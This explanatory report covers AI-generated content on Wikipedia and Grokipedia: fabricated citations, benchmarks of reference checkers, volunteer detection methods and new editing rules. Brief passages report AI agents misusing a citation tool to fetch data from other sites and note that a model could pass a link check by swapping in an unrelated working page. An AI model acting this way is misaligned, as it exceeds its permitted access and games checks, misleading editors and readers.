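Identifiers can make an irrelevant source look more convincing. PubMed, a database of medical research, numbers its papers from 1 upward, so a small number typed as a placeholder leads to a real paper. For *Why is "Trypsin-sensitive photosynthetic activities in chloroplast membranes" cited* (2026), Polygnotus searched Wikipedia for the titles of PubMed's first 1,000 papers and found hundreds of articles citing apparently irrelevant ones. The article on the Arctic char, a fish, cited a paper about lorazepam and sexual disorders.

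One biography on the list cited 18 of these papers, all with PubMed numbers between 11 and 58. Perhaps a person or program had used each footnote's position in the reference list as its PubMed number.

Polygnotus blames language models, but readers who checked the list found that editors had added at least two of the citations in 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT was released. A program that only checks whether a reference exists would approve all the citations, whoever added them, because each number leads to a real paper.

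A perfect check of whether cited sources exist would have caught the invented ones in about 12 of Wiki Education's 178 articles. It would have missed the much more common problem of real sources that don't support the text citing them, which can be found only by reading the sources.

### Do human-written articles do better?

Wiki Education did not review the 2,900 articles that Pangram left unflagged. People also cite sources that don't support their claims, so the audit can't show how much worse the flagged articles were. Wiki Education's 2026 update gives no rate for unflagged text either.

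The broadest statistics on Wikipedia's references measure whether statements have citations and whether the cited websites are considered reliable, not whether the sources support the statements. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues, 2023) found that the share of statements lacking a needed citation fell by 20 percentage points between 2010 and 2020, and that fewer than 1% of references led to websites that Wikipedia's editors had ruled unreliable. A model that attached an irrelevant reference from a reputable website to every sentence would score very well on both measures.

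FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, made WikiCrow, which searches research papers and writes Wikipedia-style articles from them. *Article-writing AI is less "prone to reasoning errors (or hallucinations)"* (Bayer, 2024) reviews a test that measured how often citations supported the statements in articles on human genes. The test used 375 statements from WikiCrow and Wikipedia articles on the same 240 genes. Experts checked each statement against its citation without knowing whether the statement came from WikiCrow or Wikipedia.

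| | Wikipedia | WikiCrow |
|---|---|---|
| Statements with no citation | 13.6% | 3.5% |
| Statements whose citation did not support them | 24.9% | 13.5% |
| Share of cited statements that failed | 28.8% | 13.9% |

More than a quarter of the cited statements in Wikipedia's gene articles failed the experts' check, even though the experts were told to accept anything a biology undergraduate would know. Some failures were minor. The researchers classed 26 of Wikipedia's errors as claims that the citations contradicted or did not support, and 16 as misplaced or overly general citations. FutureHouse was also testing its own system, and gene articles are more technical than most Wikipedia articles.

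Wiki Education doesn't explain how many failed sentences it took for an article to fail its audit. If one was enough, the failure rate of "more than two-thirds" might be no worse than normal. Suppose 29% of cited sentences fail in ordinary articles, independently of one another. An article with ten cited sentences would then have about a 97% chance of containing at least one failure.

The finding that nearly every cited sentence failed in most flagged articles is much harder to dismiss. If each sentence independently had the same 29% chance of failing, only about one article in 10,000 would have nine or more failures in ten sentences. The real share must be higher, because a careless author tends to be careless throughout, but it is unlikely to be near half of all articles.

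WikiCrow's lower failure rate also shows that machine-written articles can avoid this problem. WikiCrow finds papers first and writes from what they contain. Its makers warn that a model like GPT-4, used on its own, is still likely to make many errors. The students probably used ordinary chatbots, which are much closer to GPT-4 on its own than to WikiCrow.

### A comparison from newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* compared 100 articles that Pangram had labeled machine-written with 100 that it had labeled human-written. The researchers found at least one factual error in 41% of the articles labeled machine-written and 5% of those labeled human-written. Typical errors were invented quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates. In an article about its own history, one newspaper said it printed five days a week, when it prints twice a week.

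With 100 articles in each group, the gap is too large to be due to chance, but differences between newspapers might explain part of it. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles in papers with a circulation below 100,000 and only 1.7% in larger ones, so the flagged articles may have come more often from newsrooms with fewer people to check facts. Some of the authors work for Pangram's maker, which benefits if its flags predict errors.

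The result may not carry over to Wikipedia, mainly because the researchers checked whether claims were true, while Wiki Education checked whether the cited source contained them. News is mostly about events too recent to be in a model's training text, so a model without good notes has to guess at the details. Encyclopedia articles are usually about older subjects, so a model can state a correct fact from its training text and then cite a source that doesn't mention it. Machine-written encyclopedia articles could therefore contain fewer false claims than machine-written news but fail verification more often.

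Wiki Education could settle the question for its own articles by having staff check a mix of flagged and unflagged ones without knowing which are which. Until then, the evidence suggests only that unsupported citations, though also common in human-written articles, are far more common in articles pasted from a chatbot.

### Checking that a reference exists

Software can look up a reference by its identifier, such as a book's ISBN or a DOI, the permanent code publishers give to research papers. It can also search a catalogue for the title and compare the authors, publisher and year. Some tools ask a language model whether the reference looks real.

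*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested these methods on references to machine-learning papers. Some references were genuine, and others had one of 14 kinds of fault, from an invented DOI to a real title with a word or two changed. The table shows some of the results. Its last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that 2% of references are fake, which the researchers consider realistic for a conference.

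| Checker | Fakes caught | Genuine references wrongly flagged | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| The researchers' own tool, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 35% |

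A DOI lookup misses most fakes because a fake reference can have a real DOI copied from another paper, or none at all. Over half of the genuine references had no DOI either, so a missing DOI is only weak evidence that a reference is fake. For example, readers would not expect the invented 1934 book in the Wendle Lock entry to have one.

Database access helped GPT-5.1 catch more fake references, but the model still wrongly flagged almost half of the genuine ones. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, even though every database has gaps. The researchers suggest flagging a reference only when several databases agree that it is missing, and having a person check the other doubtful cases.

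Kim and colleagues' own two-stage system did much better. It first runs a program with fixed rules, then uses a language model for the references that the program can't resolve. They developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat this result as an upper limit.

Models that rely on memory also misclassify new papers as fake. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 76% on genuine papers from 2024 and 2025.

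*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on two sets of references. One contained fakes made by altering genuine references, and the other contained references from real manuscripts, including 467 with naturally occurring errors. Some checkers behaved very differently on the two sets.

| Checker | Genuine references wrongly flagged, artificial set | Genuine references wrongly flagged, real manuscripts |
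|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 26% |
| GPTZero's reference checker | 17% | 47% |
| The researchers' own system | 4% | 5% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the two sets give consistent results, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Their statistical test covers only fake references, of which GPTZero caught 72% in both sets, and not genuine ones, where its error rate nearly tripled. References in real manuscripts have missing fields and odd formatting, so a checker that does well on tidy examples may still wrongly flag many honest authors' references as fake.

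Their own system was reliable on both sets. It reads the reference from the page and searches the web, then checks scholarly databases if the web search is inconclusive. It caught 95% of the faulty references in real manuscripts. These results may be somewhat flattering, like most results for a tool tested on its makers' own benchmark.

Wikipedia would probably be harder than either benchmark. Databases cover recent research papers well, but they often lack the old printed books, local newspapers and sources in dozens of languages that Wikipedia's editors also cite.

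### How common are fabricated references?

The 2% assumed above may be too high for ordinary scholarly writing. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections. They searched for each title in scholarly databases, used a language model to remove items that weren't academic works, and looked up the remaining titles on Google Scholar.

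Some genuine references always fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted as fabricated only the increase in the share of unmatched references since before language models were widely used. They estimated that by August 2025, fabricated references made up 0.39% of references on the preprint site arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in the journal archive PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law.

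They estimate from these rates that papers in the four collections added 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. This number is less exact than it looks, because it assumes that the trend up to August continued until December. The method estimates a total for the whole group of papers and can't be used to identify individual fake references. The researchers consider the estimate conservative because they counted only nonexistent titles, not real titles with invented authors or dates.

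At a rate of 0.4%, only about 2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's flags in the *HALLMARK* test would be right, compared with about 10% of the two-stage system's.

Most of the affected papers had a few fabricated references among many real ones. Human review removed few of these references. The researchers estimate that 79% of the fabricated references in arXiv submissions got past the site's moderators. In bioRxiv preprints that were later published in journals, 85% of the unmatched references remained in the journal version.

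Invented references could eventually make it harder to check whether a source exists. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. That is a sensible way to recognise an old book that no database lists, but an invented reference would also pass if several authors got it from a chatbot and cited it. A Wikipedia editor who looked it up would find respectable papers citing it, much as editors found newspapers that named Alan MacMasters as the inventor of the toaster.

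### Checking that a source supports the claim

Neither benchmark covers the fault that Wiki Education found most often. Kim and colleagues explicitly leave it out because checking for it requires the full text of the source. *CiteAudit*, like their benchmark, tests only details such as titles, authors and dates.

A program that checks whether sources support a sentence first has to split the sentence into individual claims and work out which footnote belongs to each. It then obtains the source, finds the passages most likely to be relevant, and asks a language model whether they support the claim, contradict it or don't mention it.

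Each step can go wrong. The source may be a printed book or sit behind a paywall. One footnote may cover three facts when the source contains only two of them. The search may miss the right passage, and the program will then wrongly report that the source does not support the claim. Asking the model to quote the supporting sentence would help, because an ordinary text search can confirm that the quotation is in the source. A person would then only have to judge whether the quotation supports the claim.

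According to 林, a Wikipedia volunteer has built an AI tool of this kind to find mismatches between claims and sources. Ellia Lebleu of WikiProject AI Cleanup said in October 2026 that the tool also makes mistakes, but the report gives no error rate. Wiki Education wants such checks across Wikipedia and has publicly asked for ideas on how to build them.

Even a mediocre citation checker could be useful, because citations that fail verification are much more common than fabricated references. If a hypothetical checker caught 80% of faults and wrongly flagged 15% of sound citations, the share of its flags that were correct would depend heavily on how common faults were.

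| What the checker looks for | Base rate | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references at a conference | 2% | 10% |
| Unsupported claims in ordinary gene articles | 29% | 69% |
| Unsupported claims in a batch of pasted chatbot text | 70% | 93% |

The 70% is also an assumption, loosely based on Wiki Education's description of its flagged articles. If it is roughly right, volunteers could trust most of the tool's warnings about text they already suspect. The same tool would be nearly useless for finding fabricated references in conference papers. Checking whether sources support claims is harder for software, but the results would waste less of an editor's time.

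### Do newer models invent fewer references?

The cited sources probably do support what machine-written entries say, at least when the models can search the web. Zhao and colleagues summarise experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which between 20% and 91% of the references that models suggested were fabricated, depending on the model, field and question.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found much lower rates in systems that search. They collected 53,090 web addresses from the answers of ten models and research agents, which run many searches before writing a long report. They counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no saved copy of the page.

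| System | Addresses that did not work | Addresses apparently invented |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The ranges can't be compared directly, because the older experiments asked for scholarly references and this one counted web addresses. The Wayback Machine also has gaps, so some pages counted as invented may once have existed. Still, we would expect a fall like this, from at least 20% to between 3% and 13%, if models now copy most addresses from search results.

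Doing more research did not guarantee better references. The two research agents together invented 10.7% of their web addresses, compared with 4.8% for the models that only searched. But Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' addresses, so the combined rate mostly reflects its performance. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than most of the models with search.

The newest models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, date from late 2025. On a separate set of expert questions, 9.4% and 8.5% of the web addresses they cited did not work, no better than the older models' rates on the first set. The question sets differ, so this doesn't show that progress had stopped. It also doesn't show how often models from late 2026 invent references.

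Three models produced far fewer dead links when they could test the links themselves. Rao and colleagues gave them a small program that checks whether an address works and whether the Wayback Machine has a copy. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final addresses were probably invented, which doesn't fit with the 0.6%, but both figures are far below 16.0%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the program had already rejected, and 7.5% of its final links were dead.

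Part of the improvement may have come from citing fewer sources. GPT-5.1 gave about 46 web addresses per question in the main test but only 11 when it could check them.

The total number of fabricated references can still rise when the rate per reference falls, because people are using these systems more. In scholarly papers, the steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants may have contributed by making it easy to generate citations automatically.

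Better links may also change which fault editors find. The program that the three models used tests only whether a page exists. A model whose link is dead can pass the test by substituting any working page on the same subject, even one that doesn't contain the claim. The fabricated reference would then become a failed verification, which is harder for an editor to notice.

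## How do volunteer editors catch machine-written entries in practice?

Volunteers usually start from a small clue, such as a stock phrase or an unlikely burst of new articles, and then read the cited sources. On English Wikipedia, WikiProject AI Cleanup has coordinated much of this work since December 2023. Its founders had noticed unnatural writing in articles and produced similar text with ChatGPT, according to 404 Media. This gave them their first phrases to search for.

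### From a phrase to the source

The project's advice to volunteers, in Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* and in 林's account of how the group works, comes down to five steps:

1. Search Wikipedia for several stock phrases at once, preferably ones that models overused in the same period. A page with both "fostering" and "pivotal" is a better lead than a page with only one of them.
2. Find the edit that added the passage. If it dates from before 2023, a person almost certainly wrote it.
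3. Look at the author's other recent additions, and at the first version of the article, to see how far the problem extends.
4. Check whether the cited sources support the text.
5. Repair the article or remove it. If a reference doesn't exist, the claims attached to it go too. An editor can cut a bad article on a worthwhile subject to a few sentences, move it back to draft if it is under 90 days old, or nominate it for deletion.

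The second step clears many innocent people because, according to the guide, suspicious text is "startlingly often" too old to have come from a chatbot. The original edit may also contain evidence that later editors removed, such as Markdown or a chatbot's remark to its user. Some editors repeatedly correct errors in a passage without realising that a chatbot wrote all of it.

The guide also warns volunteers about their own judgement. It says heavy users of language models recognise machine-written articles about 90% of the time, so an expert who tags ten pages has "probably falsely accused one editor". That estimate holds only if about half of the pages the expert examines are machine-written. If only 100 of 1,000 pages were machine-written, an expert who was right 90% of the time about both kinds would tag 90 machine-written pages and 90 human ones, so half of the tags would be wrong. Searching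 for phrases first and discarding old text both make the tags more reliable, because they raise the share of machine-written pages among those left to examine.

An account's editing pattern can look suspicious before anyone reads its articles. Suppose an account publishes three 2,000-word articles within ten minutes. A fast typist would need about 100 minutes to type them. The timing alone doesn't prove that a machine wrote them, because the author could have written them offline over several weeks and published them together. But that explanation soon fails if the account does the same thing every day.

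Software agents can edit at this speed indefinitely, without a person at the keyboard. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others in early March 2026. Lebleu of WikiProject AI Cleanup told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, disclosed that OpenAI's agents had also tried to edit its pages. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that none of these edits went live. In some of them, the agents tried to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other websites, which is a security problem rather than fabrication.

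### What counts as proof?

Editors need different evidence depending on what they want to do:

| Action | Evidence needed | How someone can object |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a whole page quickly | A leftover chatbot reply, strange technical markup, or references that don't exist or make no sense | The page's creator can contest the deletion or ask for a review afterwards |
| Remove an editor's suspected AI text in bulk | A history of AI use, and edits that fit it in timing and pattern | Any editor can check the text and restore it |
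| Impose sanctions on an editor | More than signs of style | The editor can appeal |

The first row describes G15, one of Wikipedia's criteria for speedy deletion. Deleting an article normally takes a seven-day discussion, as heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains, but under G15 an administrator can decide alone. According to Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, G15 covers pages that only a language model could plausibly have written and that were published without reasonable human review. A page that begins "Here is your article about" meets both conditions, because anyone who had read it would have deleted that line.

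An editor who treats bad references as a sign of machine writing must first rule out innocent causes such as a typing error or a dead link. A single faulty reference isn't enough evidence, according to 林.

These signs are deliberately obvious, so G15 mostly catches careless submissions. A hoaxer can avoid it by removing the chatbot's opening line and citing real books. Only 7% of the flagged articles in Wiki Education's 2025 audit cited invented sources, so that sign would have exposed few of them. The article on the Amberlihisar fortress would probably have qualified under G15, but only after somebody checked its references.

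A high score from an AI-text detector doesn't qualify a page for G15, because detectors make mistakes, especially on formatted text, and nobody can check how they reached a score. By contrast, anyone can see a leftover chatbot reply or search for a missing book. A detector also can't tell whether a person reviewed the text, so a chatbot's draft would get the same score whether an editor checked every sentence or pasted it in unread.

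Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup guide still recommends good AI detectors for sorting through dozens of suspected edits. According to the guide, a consistently high score is a reason to investigate further, while a mixed score is weaker evidence because other editors may have rewritten part of the text.

### The ban on model-written text

Until March 2026, English Wikipedia's only guideline dedicated to AI text prohibited using a language model to write a new article from scratch. It didn't cover machine-written paragraphs added to existing articles. By then, administrators were getting more and more reports about AI text, and editors were "being overwhelmed", according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

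On 20 March, editors approved a broader rule by 44 votes to 2, although Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI generated articles* gives the count as 40 to 2. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions:

- Editors may ask a model to suggest changes to their own writing and accept some of them after reviewing them, provided the model adds no content of its own. The guideline first called these changes "refinements", but within about a week the wording had become "basic copyedits", as quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026).
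- Editors may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia if they follow separate guidance and know the original language well enough.

The ban should make some cases simpler, because an editor no longer has to show that a machine-written paragraph is false before removing it. But the editor does have to show that a machine wrote it, which may be harder. According to the guideline, some people naturally write like language models, so editors should consider whether the text follows Wikipedia's content policies and what else its author has added recently. In practice, this often means checking the sources.

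The copyediting exception also gives people an excuse. Many of Wiki Education's participants said they were "just using Grammarly to copy edit" when the detector Pangram flagged their text. In Wiki Education's experience, Grammarly's smallest corrections never triggered an alert, but its more advanced writing features did. Some people may not have realised that they had moved from correcting their own sentences to accepting new ones.

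David Lovett, a veteran editor, told Adair that the rule wasn't strict enough, but Barkeep49, who wrote an early essay on the problems AI would cause Wikipedia, praised it for recognising that models can still be useful. German Wikipedia had adopted its own ban in February with a smaller majority of almost two thirds, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

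### What happens when every edit gets a check

The best measurements of whether checks and warnings work come from Wiki Education. It sent automatic emails in the second half of 2025, had staff remove flagged text from live articles, and used a new training module to tell everyone never to paste chatbot text into Wikipedia.

Only 5% of participants had alerts for live articles, though Wiki Education had expected 25%. Of the 6,357 new editors it supported that autumn, 217 (3%) had more than one alert, counting those for practice pages.

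The 314 alerts for live articles are also about 5% of 6,357, so the 5% figure may be based on alerts rather than people. If some participants had several alerts, the share of people would be even lower.

The 25% is the less reliable figure in the comparison, because Wiki Education projected it from an earlier trend and had no group of participants who went without the warnings. If chatbot use had been about to level off anyway, the comparison would overstate the warnings' effect.

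The July 2026 update from Wiki Education has better evidence, because it follows the same measure from term to term. The share of student work that Pangram flagged was close to zero before ChatGPT, peaked in spring 2025, and fell to just above 10% after the warnings began. That figure includes practice pages, where most of the flagged text appears, so it doesn't show that the earlier 5% had doubled. The share started falling in the same term that the warnings began, after more than two years of growth, which is reasonable evidence that the warnings worked, at least on text that Pangram can detect.

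The programme has also shifted the checking to participants. Those who want their flagged text back must confirm each claim and quote the source paragraph that supports it. If they can, the text may return to Wikipedia, even if a chatbot wrote it. This saves staff from searching a long document for a fact that may not be there. It may also be more persuasive than an accusation. Many instructors tried to verify work that students swore they had written themselves, and concluded in the process that chatbots couldn't write verifiable text for Wikipedia.

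### Would it work on strangers?

Warnings are probably less effective in open editing than in a university course. A student has an instructor and often a grade to consider, while an anonymous editor can ignore a warning or open another account. Wiki Education also uses software to check every participant's edits and pays staff to follow up. It would like similar software to check all Wikipedia edits, but for now most of that work depends on a volunteer noticing a problem.

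Most students have no reason to deceive anyone, but someone promoting a company does. Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, said at a September 2026 event that promoters once had to work hard to imitate Wikipedia's neutral tone and no longer do. Wiki Education also reports that even obscure articles have become targets because chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly. A promoter may care more about reaching a chatbot's users than about reaching the article's few readers.

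The results are therefore a better guide to well-meaning newcomers, who may not know the rule. Wikipedia can now warn them before they publish. According to 林, a feature called LLM Paste Check has been on by default in English Wikipedia's visual editor since 24 September 2026. It displays a warning when someone pastes in a long enough passage that still carries hidden information showing it came from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek. The person can remove the text, or keep it and give a reason.

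Unlike a detector, the tool doesn't rely on writing style, so it should rarely flag someone who typed their own text. But it depends entirely on the hidden information, and pasting the passage into a plain-text program first would probably remove that. The warning also wouldn't appear for a software agent that never uses the visual editor. The tool can't check whether the pasted claims match their sources, either.

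### Paid translators and a limit on warnings

Language models can introduce errors even when they only have to translate an existing article. This happened in work paid for by the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a nonprofit that gives translators monthly stipends. OKA's translators used chatbots for most of the work, according to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*.

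Lebleu checked the first few translations on a list and found errors in several. A draft about the La Bourdonnayes, a French aristocratic family, cited a page of a book that didn't mention them. Other translations cited different sources from the originals or added unsourced sentences. The article on the 1879 French Senate election had gained paragraphs that cited unrelated sources.

A wrong page number might have been in the French article already, and a faithful translator would have copied it. The swapped sources and extra paragraphs are harder to excuse, because a translation shouldn't contain anything new. They are also easier to find than most unsupported claims, since an editor who reads both languages can compare the two articles without checking the cited sources.

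OKA advertised a job paying $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, with an expected output of 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on their length. In a 40-hour week, that leaves two to eight hours per article, including any source checking. Jonathan Zimmermann, OKA's founder, told 404 Media that there was no fixed quota and that translators were paid by the hour. But he said some of the worst cases involved unusually high output for the time worked, which "in retrospect was a warning sign".

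Editors decided not to ban OKA's translations. Instead, a translator who gets four justified warnings within six months for text that fails verification will be blocked if anyone finds another example. Editors may then delete that translator's work without checking each article, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it.

Whether a translator reaches this limit depends on how much volunteers check, as well as on how many mistakes the translator makes. Suppose a translator publishes 20 articles a week for six months, or 520 in all, and one in ten contains an unsupported claim. If volunteers check one article in 20, they will check 26 and find about three bad ones. The translator would stay below the limit with around 50 faulty articles on Wikipedia.

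OKA has since added a second check, in which another language model compares the finished translation with the original. This could catch added paragraphs, but it wouldn't catch a citation to a page that doesn't mention the family if the original has the same citation. Zimmermann accepts that using AI to check AI can fail, and says the second model is used in addition to human review.

### Writing is faster than checking

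The translation case also shows how unequal the work is. If an article has 20 citations and an editor needs six minutes for each, checking it takes two hours. A single translator publishing 20 such articles a week would create 40 hours of checking. At two hours each, the more than 1,500 articles that OKA says it has published would take over 3,000 hours to check. These timings are assumptions, and a citation to a printed book in a distant library could take far longer.

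Few people do this work. In 2022 one volunteer estimated that only about 100 of the 750 authorised new-page reviewers did much patrolling, and three editors placed 70% of the recent tags for suspected AI text. Much of the tagging could stop if one of those three took a long break.

Editors have shifted some of the work to whoever wants to keep the text. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets them undo a series of edits without reviewing each one if the author has a history of AI use. The author must also be inactive, blocked for AI use or willing to have the edits removed, or other editors must have agreed to the removal on a noticeboard. A blocked author must first have had time to appeal, usually about a week. For a whole article, an administrator decides after a further five-day wait.

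Anyone can reverse a removal, but they must check the content and its sources first. Suppose an author has made 200 additions and each takes half an hour to check. Checking them all would take 100 hours, while removing them in bulk might take one. If 60 of the additions were sound, Wikipedia would lose those too until somebody restored them. That loss seems reasonable when most of the text fails verification, but harder to justify when most of it is merely machine-written.

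Lists can also save time when the cited source is itself machine-written. The French news site Next identified around 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. Wikipedia had more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them, according to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026). An editor who followed one of these references might find a working page that supported the claim and see nothing wrong. Software can use the list to find all the references at once, but a person still has to decide whether to look for a better source or delete each claim, which would take about 2,500 hours at five minutes per reference.

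### Smaller editions

Each language edition makes its own rules and finds its own reviewers, so much of what English Wikipedia has built doesn't automatically carry over to the others. Searching for an English word like "fostering" doesn't help find machine-written text in Korean, and detectors have tended to miss more machine-written text in languages other than English. Even Chinese Wikipedia, a sizeable edition, was only starting to organise in October 2026. Its AI cleanup project was a placeholder page created the month before, and a related project on machine-generated content was still in preparation, 林 reports.

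Korean Wikipedia shows that a review backlog can grow quickly even when editors approve of a tool. WikiVault's tags save reviewers from searching for stock phrases, but by one editor's count, 3,366 translations were still waiting for review. A volunteer who checked five a day would need almost two years to finish, even if no new translations arrived.

Automatically generated articles already make up more than half of the Vietnamese and Serbo-Croatian editions. Many probably came from bots that fill in a template from a database, so the high share is not evidence that language models wrote most of either edition. A bot that copied the wrong column into 10,000 articles about villages could also correct all 10,000 once somebody noticed. A language model's mistakes differ from one article to the next, so editors have to correct each article separately. Both methods add articles much faster than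 an edition gains editors to watch them, and a small edition may have nobody who knows the village in question.

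## What happens when a whole encyclopedia is written by a model?

When a model writes a whole encyclopedia, a bad entry looks just like a good one, and a reader who finds a mistake can't fix it. The main example is Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched on 27 October 2025. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the entries, and no volunteer community edits them.

Musk presented Grokipedia as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considers politically biased. According to EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, he said on a podcast that xAI had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's top million articles, research "the rest of the internet", correct mistakes and add context. Entries are labeled "fact-checked by Grok", the same model that wrote them. The site had about 885,000 entries at launch and over six million by mid-January 2026, nearly as many as English Wikipedia.

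### Who corrects an entry?

At first, nobody outside xAI could change anything. A few weeks later, version 0.2 let readers suggest edits, as *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, an article from The Verge, explains:

1. A reader highlights a passage, clicks "Suggest Edit" and describes the change. The form also has room for new wording and sources.
2. Grok reviews the suggestion and approves or rejects it.
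3. If Grok approves the change, the system adds it to the entry.

In the early months, the median decision took about three minutes. Columbia Journalism Review reports that by early 2026, Grok was also making more than three quarters of the suggestions. The same model could therefore write a sentence, propose a change to it and approve the change.

Grok's decisions were not always consistent. The Verge's reporter found that similar requests worded differently got opposite answers. In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (2026), the *New York Times* journalist Charlie Savage describes getting Grok to correct most of the false claims in his entry, but only after a reader proposed an experiment to him. A correction may depend partly on how well somebody words the request.

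DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages with at least one suggested edit and found no decisions on suggestions from the previous three months. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. One was a request for Grok to add SpaceX's stock market launch, which had happened on 12 June.

Before the halt, Grok had accepted 76.5% of factual corrections. At that rate, it would have accepted nearly 10,000 of the pending suggestions, though Grok's approval doesn't prove a correction is right.

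Grok began rechecking some entries and processing suggestions again in late September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). An error on the site in late April therefore probably stayed for about five months, even if many readers reported it. On Wikipedia, the first reader to notice the error could usually have removed it.

The public log of suggestions is also unreliable, so survival times calculated from it would be wrong. Each suggestion is attached to the passage that the reader highlighted, and a mass rewrite in March apparently removed many of those passages. Accepted edits then appeared in the log as rejected. On the entry for the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten approved edits now appear as rejected, although the entry seems to include them.

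### How much of it came from Wikipedia?

At launch, much of Grokipedia was Wikipedia's text with changes. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 883,858 entries, nearly the whole site, and matched them by title with Wikipedia articles. They split both versions into short overlapping passages, converted each passage into numbers that represent its meaning, and measured how similar the best-matching passages were.

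Of the entries, 56% had a notice that the text was adapted from Wikipedia. Their average similarity to Wikipedia was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical, while the others averaged 0.77. Entries without the notice could still contain copied text. The one on India's Mejia Thermal Power Station copied its opening from Wikipedia word for word, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, February 2026) modelled which Wikipedia articles Grokipedia included at launch and which of those Grok rewrote. With other factors held constant, an article in the group with the fewest readers had a 0.5% chance of inclusion, compared with 83% for an article in the group with the most. Grok was more likely to rewrite articles that had many references or recent disputes.

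Hadad and colleagues also mapped who did what to whom in entries on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. The two encyclopedias' maps were largely the same. They differed mainly in praise and in the language of conflict, and only on some topics.

The study counted every entry without the notice as rewritten, so it would count the power station's copied text as Grok's own. Its figures for rewriting are therefore approximate.

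The copying also makes Grokipedia's early accuracy hard to interpret. A correct entry from 2025 may be correct because Wikipedia's volunteers wrote it. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) reports that more recent versions seem to rely less on Wikipedia's wording.

### What does it cite?

Triedman and Mantzarlis checked the cited websites against a list that Wikipedia's editors keep of sources they have often discussed.

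| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sites | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sites | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted site | 0.6% | 5.5% |

The last row exaggerates the difference, because Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources and so had more chances to include a bad one. Blacklisted sites made up only about 0.1% of its citations, compared with 0.04% of Wikipedia's.

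A test based on Wikipedia editors' preferences also favors Wikipedia. But ratings from outside Wikipedia gave a similar result, with well-rated sites making up 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Neither set of ratings covers most of the cited sites. Triedman worked part-time as a contractor for a Wikimedia business, though the study was independent of it.

Some entries cited Grok, the same model that wrote them. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations to Grok conversations that users had shared. The entry on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt cited one in which a user had asked Grok to dig up dirt on him. Grok ended its answer by describing the results as "some solid, some speculative".

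Mehdizadeh and colleagues made a more recent comparison, using entries from September 2026. They matched 1,000 of the most heavily revised Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia counterparts, then repeated the analysis on 200 articles from Wikipedia's list of core topics. They used a language model to sort the citations by type.

| | Most revised: Wikipedia | Most revised: Grokipedia | Core topics: Wikipedia | Core topics: Grokipedia |
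|---|---|---|---|---|
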